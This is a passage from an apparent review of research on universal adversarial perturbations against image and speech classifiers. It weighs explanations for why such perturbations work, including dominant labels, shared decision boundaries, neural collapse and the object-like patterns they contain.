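The choice of images also matters when there are few of them. With only ten ImageNet images, a perturbation for VGG16 reached a targeted success rate of 66.0%, while one computed from ten Places365 images reached 0.7%. With 100 images, the rates were 78.7% and 53.1%, and with 1,000 there was no longer a difference. Luck could account for part of the gap at ten images, but the gap would not be this large if the images were interchangeable noise. The search plausibly needs enough variety in the photographs to find a pattern that works on all of them.

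The experiment confirmed a prediction that could have failed, since not every method works well with proxy images. When Mopuri and colleagues used the original DeepFool-based algorithm with proxy data, its fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 28.2%, compared with 78.9% with ImageNet images. The targeted perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed from COCO still fooled GoogLeNet on 76.8% of images. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their account over explanations based on the curvature of the decision boundary.

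That inference is weaker, because the two algorithms differ in more than the explanation that inspired them. COCO and PASCAL VOC also contain many of the same everyday objects as ImageNet. If universal perturbations exploited a property shared by all natural photographs, proxy photographs would work just as well. The experiment shows that the perturbation doesn't depend on the particular training images. The noise account requires this, but other accounts are compatible with it too.

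### Real noise is a poor substitute for photographs

Taken literally, the claim that the network treats the image as noise suggests that the perturbation could be computed on actual noise, or on no picture at all. Zhang and colleagues tried both for the target class "sea lion" on VGG19. The perturbation computed on plain white images changed 37.0% of labels but produced "sea lion" only 0.1% of the time. With Gaussian noise, the rates were 33.5% and zero. With COCO photographs, the perturbation produced "sea lion" 72.3% of the time.

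The white-background perturbation is an instructive failure. It looked much like the successful ones, and when the network received it alone, the highest logit was "sea lion". A network can therefore classify a pattern as a sea lion in isolation and almost never do so once the pattern is on a photograph. Being classified alone is not enough to dominate. (The perturbation computed on Gaussian noise didn't pass even the first test. The network called it a zebra, possibly because of its stripes.)

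Untargeted perturbations show a milder version of the same problem. In the 2021 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues computed them from several kinds of artificial image and averaged the fooling rates over five networks. Plain flat images gave 62.1%, uniform random noise 61.4% and Gaussian noise 67.9%. Jigsaw-like images made of smooth patches, with a pattern that was finer in some images than in others, gave 84.1%. They designed these to imitate the local smoothness of photographs and their mixture of coarse and fine detail. Real training images gave about 94%. So photographs interfere with a perturbation in a particular way, and it has to be computed against similar images to withstand them.

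It is also unclear what the network's response to the perturbation alone measures. The perturbation's values all lie within 10/255 of zero, so on its own it is a nearly uniform image with a faint pattern, unlike any photograph in the training data. Even a blank image produces nonzero logits, because the layers add learned constants. L_b therefore mixes the response to the pattern with the response to a blank background. The Pearson correlation also does not depend on scale. If all the perturbation's logits in the four-class example were ten times smaller, their correlation with the sum would still be 0.85.

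The noise results suggest that this shared background is sometimes substantial. For the water tower on AlexNet, the logits of the sum correlated 0.92 with the photograph's and 0.56 with those of the noise alone. Three correlations constrain one another:

r(a, b) ≥ r(a, c) r(b, c) − √( (1 − r(a, c)²)(1 − r(b, c)²) )

Allowing for rounding, the logits of the photograph and the noise must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.17, although the two images are unrelated and the method assumes a value close to zero. A simple control would be to compare the logits of the perturbed photograph with those of a blank image instead of those of the perturbation. If these also correlated, that part of the correlation with the perturbation would not be due to its pattern.

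In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran a different kind of control, replacing their usual loss with one that pulls the logits for the perturbed images towards those for the perturbation alone. This loss directly maximises the similarity that the account emphasises. If that similarity were what makes a perturbation effective, the new loss should do at least as well as the usual one.

| Loss | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
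|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from the clean image | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| Pull towards the perturbation alone | 95.7% | 90.7% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 80.2% |

The two losses give nearly equal fooling rates on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the second does ten points worse on ResNet152. Combining them also did worse than using the first alone. The second loss may be harder to optimise, because adjusting the perturbation changes both outputs that the loss compares. Still, the results fit better with the view that dominance is a usual by-product of a strong attack than with the view that it is the cause.

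### Perturbations that affect some classes and spare others

A photograph's content affects whether a universal perturbation succeeds, so the photograph is not pure noise to the network. When Zhang and colleagues aimed a universal perturbation at "red panda" on VGG19, its success rate was 100% for the most vulnerable classes and around 40% for the most resistant ones. As with untargeted perturbations, the resistant photographs tended to have fine, repetitive detail, such as a peacock's feathers. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a similar dependence for perturbations meant to turn one class into another. Turning one kind of dog into another was easier than turning perfume into a padlock.

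Uneven effects across classes don't always count against the claim. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that one universal perturbation lowered accuracy on all of CIFAR-10's ten classes except "bird". If "bird" was the dominant label, this is to be expected, as with "left" in the speech experiments. But a single dominant label can protect only one class, so it doesn't explain why many CIFAR-100 classes kept a high accuracy.

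The strongest counter-evidence comes from perturbations designed to spare some classes, and much the same group of researchers produced it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, looked for a single perturbation that makes a network misclassify a chosen group of classes without affecting the others. Half of each batch comes from the chosen classes, and one part of the loss lowers the logit of the original label for these images. The other half comes from the remaining classes, and the other part of the loss preserves their original labels.

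On ResNet152, with three kinds of aircraft as the chosen group and a budget of 15 instead of 10, the perturbation lowered accuracy on aircraft by 78.7 percentage points, from 86.0%. Accuracy on all other classes fell by 16.1 points, from 78.3%. The gap was much smaller for a group of "space" classes on VGG16, where accuracy fell by 20.0 points on the group and 18.5 points on all other classes.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, chose both the class to attack and the label it should receive, such as "flagpole" and "sewing machine". Across ten such pairs on each of four ImageNet networks, again with a budget of 15, an average of about 75% of images in the attacked class received the chosen label, compared with about 16% of images from other classes. For one pair of German traffic signs, the rates on VGG-16 were 100% and 1.1%.

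These results rule out the literal version of the claim. The same pattern is added to every picture, so any difference in how the network responds to a flagpole and a traffic light, or to an aircraft and a dog, must come from the picture. But the perturbation could still make a fixed contribution. If the logits for the perturbed image are roughly the sum of those for the image and those for the perturbation, a pattern that greatly lowers the "flagpole" logit and slightly raises the "sewing machine" logit would change the labels of flagpole pictures and leave most other labels unchanged. The network would then be responding to both the image and the perturbation, and neither would be noise.

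The search also tends to find a pattern that overrides most pictures, whatever they show, unless the loss penalises this. When Benz and colleagues removed the part of the loss that protects the other classes, the network gave the chosen label to nearly all images of the attacked class, but also to 74.5% of the other ImageNet images and 98.7% of the other CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they attacked five classes of CIFAR-100. A perturbation computed from those classes alone lowered their accuracy by 63.2 points and that of the other 95 classes by 53.7 points, although the search had used no pictures from those 95.

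## Why do some labels dominate and not others?

An untargeted search doesn't specify a target label, yet the network often gives most of the perturbed images the same label. Simple arithmetic explains a good part of this. Suppose that a perturbation adds about the same list of numbers, called the shift, to the logits of every image. The table shows how a shift of (0, 1, 6) affects three images in a network with three classes.

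| Logits before | Label before | Logits after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | class 1 | (5, 3, 7) | class 3 |
| (2, 5, 1) | class 2 | (2, 6, 7) | class 3 |
| (1, 2, 5) | class 3 | (1, 3, 11) | class 3 |

With the perturbation, the network classifies all three images as class 3, which has the largest shift. It already classified the third image as class 3, so the perturbation changes only two of the three labels, and the fooling rate is two thirds.

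Write z for an image's original logits and s for the shift. The image can move from class i to class j only if

s_j − s_i > z_i − z_j

An image's label changes only if the shift favours the new class over the old one by more than the old class's lead. If the shift in the example were half as large, (0, 0.5, 3), the first two images would keep their labels.

The same arithmetic suggests why a search that accepts any change of label tends to raise one logit. Lowering the logit of class 1 by 6 would change only the first image's label. In ImageNet, lowering one logit can affect only the images that have that label, about one in a thousand, while raising it can affect every other image. Raising two logits equally is slightly worse than raising one, because the images of both classes then keep their labels. With the shift (0, 6, 6), only one of the three images changes its label. With 1,000 classes,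 raising a second logit reduces the share of images that change label by only 0.1 percentage points, so the arithmetic gives a reason to expect a few dominant labels rather than many, but little reason to expect one rather than two.

### Where the example breaks down

A real network's logits are not a linear function of the pixels, so the same perturbation shifts the logits of different images by different amounts. The shared shift is therefore at best an approximation. It seems to be a decent one on VGG16, since the class ranking for the perturbation alone closely matched the average ranking for the perturbed images.

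A shared shift doesn't explain the results on other networks. On five of the seven chest X-ray networks discussed earlier, images moved in both directions between two classes, which a shared shift can't cause because it can't favour each class over the other. The starting class also matters more than the example suggests. In the small replication by Radji, images often moved to a label in their own category. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues computed universal perturbations with a different method in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). They found an average fooling rate of 46% on VGG-16, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. A shared shift could produce some of that spread, because the network recognises some classes by wider margins than others.

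A strong perturbation also doesn't have to concentrate on one label. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on VGG19. The top label received 92.9% of perturbed images with the paper's own method and 87.3% with the gradient method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. It received only 15.7% with the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and 1.6% with the generator that Mopuri and colleagues trained for variety. Yet these last two methods have published fooling rates of 78% and 84% on the same network. Concentrating on one label is an efficient way to change many labels, and the gradient methods readily produce perturbations that do this.

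The example also leaves open why a particular class gets the largest shift. Researchers have proposed four explanations.

### Do the dominant labels fill more of the input space?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested in 2016 that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of all possible images. A label with a large region would be a good target because a perturbation could push most photographs into it. They did not test this hypothesis.

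Vadillo and colleagues tested it on their speech network by generating one million random sounds, each a list of 16,000 values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network labelled them all "silence", so the other eleven classes together very probably fill less than 0.0004% of the space. If volume decided which label dominates, "silence" would dominate. But it received practically none of the changed labels in any of the thirty runs, including those in which the usual dominant labels were barred.

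This result refutes the literal hypothesis for that network, but the random sounds are loud static. Their Euclidean distance from any given recording of a word is typically at least √(16,000/3), or about 73, while the perturbations could move a recording by only 0.1. A million samples that far away give no information about which labels lie close to real speech.

The test by Zhang and colleagues started from photographs instead. As described earlier, their random noise changed many labels but produced "brain coral" no more often than chance. If region size were the only cause of dominance, and a label's share of the images were proportional to its region, noise should usually have led to "brain coral". That label took 90.1% of the perturbed images on VGG16, so its region would have to fill more space than those of the other 999 labels combined.

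That is better evidence about the surroundings of natural images, because it shows that "brain coral" takes up little of the volume that noise reaches around them. But noise is a poor way to find a region that lies in one particular direction. A VGG16 input usually has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a random step of length 2,000 moves the picture only about 5 units along any direction fixed in advance. If a region began 100 units away in one direction and went on indefinitely, noise of this size would almost never reach it, even though the region would be enormous. A perturbation aimed straight at it would need only a twentieth of the usual Euclidean budget.

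The regions of dominant labels may still lie close to most natural images in some shared direction, even if they fill little of the surrounding volume. This weaker hypothesis is consistent with both tests, but it makes "large" a misleading description of the regions and is hard to distinguish from the shared-boundary account below.

### The dominant label changes with the images and the loss

A third result counts against any explanation based only on a fixed property of each label's region. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from images of a single class, repeated runs with the same class mostly gave the same dominant label, but a different class gave a different one. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack Supplementary Material* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists eight examples.

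| Class used to compute the perturbation | Dominant label |
|---|---|
| carbonara | brain coral |
| quilt | candle |
| miniature pinscher | Irish wolfhound |
| accordion | peacock |
| tow truck | dome |
| scoreboard | pillow |
| Sussex spaniel | timber wolf |
| shield | German short-haired pointer |

These perturbations can still change most of a network's labels. The one computed from quilts changed 91.8% of VGG16's labels on the whole validation set, compared with 97.4% for one computed from all classes. The gap was larger on ResNet152, at 77.6% compared with 90.2%.

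The weaker hypothesis could still hold if different photographs are close to different labels. That is plausible for the two dog breeds in the left column, whose dominant labels were another dog and a wolf. It is less obvious why a candle would be close to a quilt, or a pointer to a shield. In any case, a pattern computed from quilts has to work on photographs of nearly everything else to reach 91.8%. So it seems that a small pattern can move most photographs to any of several labels in VGG16, and that something other than the size of the labels' regions determines which one.

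*Dominant Patterns* reports the same instability with a different loss, which pulls the network's output for the perturbed images towards its output for the pattern alone. The table gives the dominant label and its share of the perturbed test images for each of three image sources. The third source is 4,000 generated images covering four classes.

| Images used | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 | DenseNet121 |
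|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | sock, 84.1% | common iguana, 92.9% | theater curtain, 84.4% | carton, 77.5% |
| COCO | church, 85.2% | common iguana, 87.9% | theater curtain, 84.3% | theater curtain, 74.3% |
| Artificial pictures | brain coral, 85.8% | spider monkey, 55.3% | vestment, 62.1% | borzoi, 28.1% |

On VGG19 and ResNet152, the dominant label stayed the same when COCO photographs replaced ImageNet ones, but on VGG16 it changed with every image source. Ye and colleagues repeated the runs and found a stable dominant label for each combination of network and images, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

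The dominant label also depends on the loss. On VGG16 with ImageNet images, this loss led to "sock", while the losses of Zhang and colleagues and of *FG-UAP* led to "brain coral". Speaking of "the dominant label" of a network is therefore somewhat misleading. The network makes certain labels easy to reach, and the images and the loss help determine which of them the search finds.

### Is the network more sensitive to some classes?

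Vadillo and colleagues proposed that a label dominates when the network is especially sensitive to patterns it associates with that label. As their algorithm computed a perturbation, they first tracked the fooling rate, the share of inputs that moved to the dominant class, and the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belongs to that class. The correlations below are averages over ten runs, measured during the first pass through the recordings.

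| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fooling rate and confidence in the perturbation alone | 0.79 |
| Fooling rate and share moved to the dominant class | 0.87 |
| Share moved to the dominant class and confidence in the perturbation alone | 0.91 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The algorithm accepts a change to the perturbation only if it raises the fooling rate, so the rate never falls during a run. Anything else that tends to grow as the perturbation develops will correlate with the fooling rate, whether or not one causes the other.

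The next experiment is much stronger because it removes the fooling rate from the search. Vadillo and colleagues looked for a perturbation v that maximises the network's confidence in one chosen class when it receives v alone:

maximise f_t(v), subject to ‖v‖ ≤ 0.1

Here f_t is the confidence in class t, and the budget is the same as before. Each search used no recordings, started from very faint random noise and took up to 100 gradient steps. Vadillo and colleagues ran 100 searches for each of the twelve classes, then added the resulting perturbations to real recordings.

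| Class the perturbation was optimised for | Average fooling rate | Share of changed labels that went to this class |
|---|---|---|
| left | 32.6% | 96% |
| unknown | 30.3% | 95% |
| up | 25.5% | 93% |
| stop | 25.1% | 92% |
| no | 23.5% | 93% |
| right | 23.3% | 92% |
| go | 23.0% | 92% |
| down | 22.6% | 87% |
| off | 21.6% | 92% |
| on | 19.5% | 88% |
| silence | 17.9% | 84% |
| yes | 16.9% | 83% |

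The best of these perturbations had fooling rates fairly close to the 37.9% average of the ordinary universal ones. "Left" and "unknown", the usual dominant labels, did significantly better than the other ten. "Up" came third, and it was also the label that most often became dominant when the researchers barred the first two. The ranking doesn't match dominance perfectly, since "stop" came fourth but never dominated, while "right" and "go" occasionally did.

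The search measures sensitivity without any recordings, and the resulting order still agrees with which labels dominate in ordinary runs, so it isn't circular to say that the network is more "sensitive" to the dominant labels. The experiment doesn't explain why the network is more sensitive to "left" than to "yes". Accuracy isn't the reason, because the network recognised 90% of the "left" recordings and 94% of the "yes" ones, and "unknown" was the class it recognised worst, at 66%.

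There is some similar evidence for images. "Brain coral" was the easiest of eleven targets on VGG16 for the method introduced in *FG-UAP*. *FG-UAP* also tested the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues on the same targets, and its success rate was 91.4% for "brain coral" and between 24.3% and 82.3% for the others. The two methods use different losses, so their agreement makes it more likely that the advantage comes from the network. But eleven labels out of 1,000 is a small sample, and it doesn't include "sock" or "church", which dominated the same network in *Dominant Patterns*.

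The speech result may not carry over directly to images. Sensitivity to a pattern in isolation was apparently enough for the pattern to fool the speech network fairly often. The "sea lion" pattern from the previous section, computed on white backgrounds, worked alone but almost never on photographs. A pattern presumably fools an image network only if the network is sensitive to it in the presence of a photograph.

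### Do the nearest boundaries belong to the dominant labels?

A more geometric explanation starts from the smallest perturbation that changes one input's label, which points straight at the nearest decision boundary. If the nearest boundaries lie in similar directions for many inputs, one perturbation can push many of those inputs across. If most of those boundaries lead into the same class, that class will dominate.

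To find shared directions, researchers collect, for many inputs, the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They scale these perturbations to equal length and compute a singular value decomposition, which gives a list of perpendicular directions, the singular vectors, ranked by how much of the collection each accounts for. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that for images a few directions account for much more than the rest, whereas if the perturbations had nothing in common, all directions would account for about the same amount. Random mixtures of these directions changed nearly 38% of labels, compared with about 10% for ordinary random vectors of the same size.

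Vadillo and colleagues applied this method to speech and asked which labels the directions lead to. Unlike with images, the smallest perturbations in the raw sound wave had no more in common than random noise did. Shared directions appeared only after the conversion that the network applies to every recording, which turns the sound into a 99 × 40 grid of numbers describing how its frequency content changes over time. But random noise also had shared directions after this conversion, so they could come from the conversion rather than the network's boundaries.

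They therefore used the directions from random noise as a control, and added singular vectors of both kinds directly to the converted recordings. Each vector had a length of 100, about the size of the change that a universal perturbation causes at this stage. The table compares the first 50 vectors of each kind.

| | From the smallest perturbations | From random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average fooling rate | 56.3% | 18.7% |
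| Vectors for which "left" and "unknown" received over half of the changed labels | 84% | 32% |
| Vectors for which they received a still larger majority | 62% (over 80% of changed labels) | 2% (over 70% of changed labels) |

The difference is large, especially in the last row, where the control had the easier threshold. The directions that cross many boundaries lead mainly to the two labels that usually dominate. Random mixtures of the vectors gave similar fooling rates as long as they used only the strongest directions. With up to 100 vectors, mixtures from the smallest perturbations changed about 48% of labels, compared with 17% for the control. With 500 vectors, they changed only 18%, because the weaker directions diluted the stronger ones.

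In the control, where the directions came from random noise, "left" and "unknown" together made up more than half of the changed labels for about a third of the vectors. An even spread over the eleven wrong classes would have given them 18%. The network seems somewhat biased towards these labels even when the directions are chosen without using its decision boundaries, which fits the idea that it is generally more sensitive to them.

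This experiment describes the geometry without explaining its origin. The algorithm that found the universal perturbations also builds them from steps towards the nearest boundaries, so it was bound to inherit whatever those boundaries have in common. That makes the account convincing for the DeepFool-based algorithm, but it would be useful to repeat the test with the gradient methods, which don't look for the nearest boundary. (A later section takes up the curvature of these boundaries.)

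### Does it come from the last layer?

The fourth explanation, from *FG-UAP*, concerns the last-layer features, which are the numbers a network computes just before the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. If a perturbation caused the same change in the last-layer features of every image, it would therefore cause the same shift in every image's logits, as in the three-class example.

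Papyan, Han and Donoho described how these features behave late in training in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). Researchers often continue to train a network after it classifies every training image correctly. During this phase, the features of the images in each class bunch together until they nearly coincide with the class average, a process called neural collapse. The class averages also move into a symmetrical arrangement, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, summarise in formulas. Measured from the overall average, all the class averages become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches

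−1/(C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. With three classes the angle is 120 degrees, and with 1,000 it is just over 90. The network then effectively assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

Ye and colleagues argue that this loss of variety is the essential reason universal perturbations exist. If the network represents all quilts in nearly the same way, a pattern that fools it on one quilt should fool it on most of them. They therefore attack the last-layer features directly and offer three results to support their argument.

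Their perturbations fooled all six convolutional networks more often than earlier ones did, by about one to five percentage points. They also found that the ratio of feature variation within classes to variation between classes was lower for perturbed images than for clean ones. In their view, the perturbation gathers the features of most images around one new direction. When they computed perturbations from one image per class instead of fifty, the fooling rate fell by less than one percentage point on every network.

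The second result depends partly on the choice to group perturbed images by the label the network predicted. Since the network predicts labels from these same features, this tends to group images with similar features, which would lower the ratio even if the perturbation did not bring the features closer together.

The third result is weak evidence for collapse within classes, because an effective perturbation can be computed without an image from every class. In the same paper, a perturbation computed from 32 images, with random rotations and flips for variety, changed 97.2% of VGG16's labels. Those images can represent at most 32 of the 1,000 classes. The quilts go further and use one class in place of all the others. Similarities across classes must therefore matter more than similarities within a class.

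Neural collapse makes images of the same class alike, but it pushes different classes as far apart as possible. It could explain why one pattern fools the network on most quilts, but not why the same pattern also works on airliners and makes the network label both "brain coral". Complete collapse wouldn't favour any label either, because all the class averages would be equally far from one another and a push towards any of them would work equally well. The preference for "brain coral" must have another source, probably how easily the earlier layers turn a faint pattern into a push in that direction.

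Su and colleagues provide a check on this account, although they studied image-specific perturbations on the smaller datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In ordinary networks, untargeted perturbations destroyed the orderly arrangement of the features, while targeted ones moved each image's features almost exactly to the direction of the target class's average. A small change in the pixels can therefore move the features from one class to another, as the account requires.

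They also found neural collapse in adversarially trained models, although with more variation within each class. These models resist small image-specific perturbations fairly well, and an input that resists every perturbation within a budget also resists every universal perturbation within that budget. Collapse alone therefore doesn't make a network vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that collapse is the essential cause.

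It is also uncertain how far neural collapse applies to the images in question. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on test images. Ye and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images, but they report values comparable to those Papyan and colleagues found.

The best evidence that the last layers help determine the dominant label comes from an experiment in *Dominant Patterns*. Ye and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet and retrained only the later layers to recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When they added the pattern that had made the original network label ImageNet photographs "common iguana", the new network labelled 99.99% of the images "frog". The fooling rate was 89.5%, close to the maximum of 90% for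 ten equally common classes. Evidently the pattern moves nearly all images to the same place in the network's internal representation, and the label depends on how the final layers classify that place.

CLIP models allow a test of this idea because users can change the list of labels. If a perturbation moves all images in the same direction within the model's internal representation, the dominant label should be the one furthest in that direction, and it should change when the list does. The varied predictions that Huang and colleagues found across datasets fit this explanation. They would also fit a perturbation that moves different images in different directions, and the researchers did not measure which happens.

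### Which explanations are compatible?

The accounts based on class sensitivity and on shared boundaries probably describe the same thing. In DeepFool's approximation, for a given gap between two logits, the boundary is closer when the rival's logit rises more steeply relative to the current one. If the logit for "left" rises steeply, and in much the same direction for most recordings, then the boundary with "left" is close to most recordings. The model is also highly sensitive to a pattern along that direction, which raises the logit for "left" by a large and fairly constant amount across those recordings.

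Neural collapse is compatible with this, since it concerns where in the network images lose their individual differences. Of the four explanations, only the one based on volume alone conflicts with the others. It predicts the same dominant label for any choice of images and loss, which the VGG16 results contradict.

The remaining explanations lead to different predictions. If sensitivity determines which labels dominate, the labels that are easiest to produce in a targeted attack should also dominate when no target is chosen. This holds for the top three speech labels and for "brain coral", and measuring the targeted success rate for "sock" and "church" on VGG16 would be a simple further test. If shared boundaries determine which labels dominate, the dominant label should depend on which images the search uses, because different images have different boundaries nearby. The experiments with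 single classes support this, although nobody seems to have checked whether the boundary with "candle" is the nearest one for most quilt images.

If neural collapse is responsible, dominance should grow stronger as a network's features bunch together. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is gradual and begins before the network classifies all its training images correctly. Researchers could therefore test this by saving copies of one network throughout training, computing a universal perturbation for each and checking whether the top label's share grows as collapse progresses. Ye and colleagues studied only finished networks, so their results can't separate the effect of collapse from the effects of everything else a network learns.

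## What do universal perturbations look like, and which parts carry the class?

A universal perturbation is a picture, so if a network responds to one as it would to a sea lion, we can check whether it looks like a sea lion. The perturbation would be almost invisible on a grey background at its real strength, so researchers increase the contrast before printing it.

Much of what then appears is texture. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) shows untargeted perturbations computed with six different losses. The patterns varied with the loss but hardly changed when COCO photographs replaced ImageNet ones. They had an even texture in the middle and more object-like texture near the borders. Weng and colleagues attribute this layout to the main object's usual position in the middle of a photograph.

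The scale of the texture has a large effect on the fooling rate. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) varied a setting that controls the scale. For perturbations computed from 1,000 photographs, one per class, the fooling rate was 80.3% at a setting of 1, 92.7% at 8 and 54.0% at 32. With 100 photographs, ten from each of ten classes, the rates at those settings were 25.8%, 87.8% and 44.3%.

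Targeted perturbations also contain fragments of objects. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reported patterns resembling the target class, and a bird-like shape in the corner of an untargeted perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) found that perturbations for networks that label every pixel had local structure resembling the fixed target scene. Zhang and colleagues noticed "sea lion-like patterns" in their "sea lion" perturbations for several networks. The clearest examples come from Park and colleagues, whose perturbations for ten broad ImageNet classes contain dog and cat heads, birds, outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and mushrooms.

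### What magnification does to the pattern

The main perturbations in the study by Park and colleagues have a Euclidean norm of 6, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 input with three colour channels, that is a change of about 0.015 per value, or 4 out of 255. For display, Park and colleagues cut off values more than three standard deviations from zero and stretched the rest to cover the full range. This multiplies the contrast by about eleven, so a faint bird head looks as vivid as one in a photograph. It also hides differences in strength, because weak and strong perturbations end up with similar contrast.

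The viewer therefore sees a high-contrast pattern by itself, while the network receives a faint version added to a photograph. A pattern that looks convincing to the viewer also may not affect the network, as the "sea lion" pattern computed on white backgrounds showed.

The choice of which perturbations to show can also mislead. Park and colleagues showed perturbations for all ten broad classes, but for the full ImageNet model they say they hand-picked the classes with the most salient patterns. On CIFAR-10, their search occasionally failed for "bird" and "cat", and the resulting patterns lacked recognisable content. Those failures are mild evidence that a perturbation's appearance is related to its effectiveness, which the next experiment tested more directly.

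### Which patches work alone?

Park and colleagues cut 64 patches of 80 × 80 pixels from random places in a targeted perturbation. They added each patch on its own to the test images and measured how often a ResNet-18 gave the target label. They did this for all ten classes and both ways of limiting the perturbation's size, then looked at the patches with the highest and lowest success rates.

The patches that looked most like the target class were the most successful. With a Euclidean limit, some patches were much stronger than others, so the best ones might have worked only because they contained larger pixel changes. To rule this out, Park and colleagues scaled every patch up to the norm of the strongest. With a limit on the largest pixel change, the patches already had similar norms and needed no scaling. The team also varied the strength of several patches from one "bird" perturbation,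 and the more recognisable patches worked better at every strength.

This is good evidence that the bird heads affect the network, but weaker evidence that most of the perturbation's signal comes from the most recognisable regions. A patch of this size covers about 13% of the image, so 64 of them have a total area about eight times that of the image, and several of the best patches may contain the same bird head. The researchers also judged the resemblance themselves, knowing the target class, and report no numerical measure of it.

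In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied image-specific perturbations without relying on judgment by eye. For each photograph, they averaged perturbations computed on 270 networks, then used existing outlines of the objects to split the average into an object part and a background part. The object part lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack method. The background part lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. This method can't be applied directly to a universal perturbation, which has no object to outline, but the result agrees with the patch test.

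The less recognisable patches still contribute. Under a Euclidean limit, strong pixel changes in one place leave less room for changes elsewhere, and the unsuccessful patches were faint. A limit on the largest pixel change involves no such trade-off, so the search can fill the whole image, and patches that did little alone might have been filler. Park and colleagues tested this by blanking out those patches or replacing them with copies of the most successful ones. Both changes lowered the success rate of the whole perturbation.

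The patches must interact, because replacing weak patches with strong ones should have helped if each patch added a fixed amount to the target's logit. Their separate success rates therefore can't be added up to explain the whole perturbation's success. Park and colleagues say the weak patches provide a small boost but don't explain its cause.

### What happens when the pattern moves?

Park and colleagues tested whether perturbations still work when shifted, just as a bird is still a bird elsewhere in the picture. For each of 256 test photographs, they computed an image-specific perturbation aimed at "bird". They then shifted it horizontally and vertically in steps of four pixels, added it to the same photograph and checked whether the network still classified the result as "bird". The shifts wrapped around the image edges, but the results were similar without wrapping. For comparison, they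 shifted ten universal perturbations of the same norm and added each to all 256 photographs.

The image-specific perturbations fell to chance (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels, less than 4% of the image's width. The universal ones lost some of their effect after shifts of various sizes but still did better than chance. Park and colleagues call them spatially invariant "to a large degree" in one place and "somewhat robust" to shifts in another, and the second description seems closer to the result.

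They also give an argument for why universality should lead to this tolerance. Let T be a shift, T⁻¹ the shift that undoes it, and t the target label. If v works on most photographs, it should also work on most shifted photographs:

k( T(x) + v ) = t

Now shift this whole perturbed image back. The photograph returns to its original position, and the perturbation moves the other way:

T⁻¹( T(x) + v ) = x + T⁻¹(v)

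If the network gives an image the same label when its content is shifted, then k( x + T⁻¹(v) ) = t, so the shifted perturbation works on the original photograph. Since T could be any shift, the perturbation should work in any position. This argument doesn't apply to an image-specific perturbation, which has to work only on x, not on T(x).

The argument assumes that shifted photographs are as typical as unshifted ones and that the network ignores position. Neither is exactly true, because wrap-around leaves a seam inside the picture, photographers tend to centre their subjects, and convolutional networks are only approximately insensitive to shifts. Weng and colleagues observed an even middle and object-like borders, which suggests that the search exploits where objects usually are, contrary to the first assumption.

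The argument still gives a useful lower limit when the assumptions hold only roughly. Suppose v succeeds on 80% of shifted photographs, and shifting a perturbed photograph back changes the network's label in 15% of cases. The shifted perturbation must then succeed on at least 65% of the original photographs. If both assumptions held exactly, shifting the perturbation would not lower its success rate, so the drop that Park and colleagues measured comes from departures from those assumptions.

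They computed the perturbations from unshifted images, so the search did not directly train them to tolerate shifts. The shift test separates universal perturbations from image-specific ones. They take this tolerance as a sign that universal perturbations are closer to human vision, but the test doesn't show that people would recognise what is in them, because regular stripes also look much the same after a shift and needn't resemble any object.

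### Why more images give clearer birds

A universal "bird" perturbation contains birds, whereas one computed for a single image looks like noise. Park and colleagues computed "bird" perturbations from increasing numbers of photographs and found that the patterns became more recognisable, though the improvement was obvious only from about 64 photographs.

A plausible reason is that each added photograph leaves fewer incidental details that the search can use. The pattern has to work on many backgrounds, and a bird's head is a reasonable candidate. Park and colleagues got similar but less pronounced patterns when they used many altered copies of one photograph instead of different photographs, so variety evidently strengthens the effect but isn't required for it.

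Averaging perturbations over networks also brings out shapes. For one common attack method, Menn and colleagues magnified image-specific perturbations and classified them with a VGG-16 network that had not been used to compute them. It identified the original photograph's class from 5.5% of the perturbations computed on a single network, close to the 5% expected by chance, and from 56.0% of the averaged ones. They argue that each network adds its own noise and captures only some of the object's features, so averaging removes noise and combines the features.

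### Do repeated runs find the same pattern?

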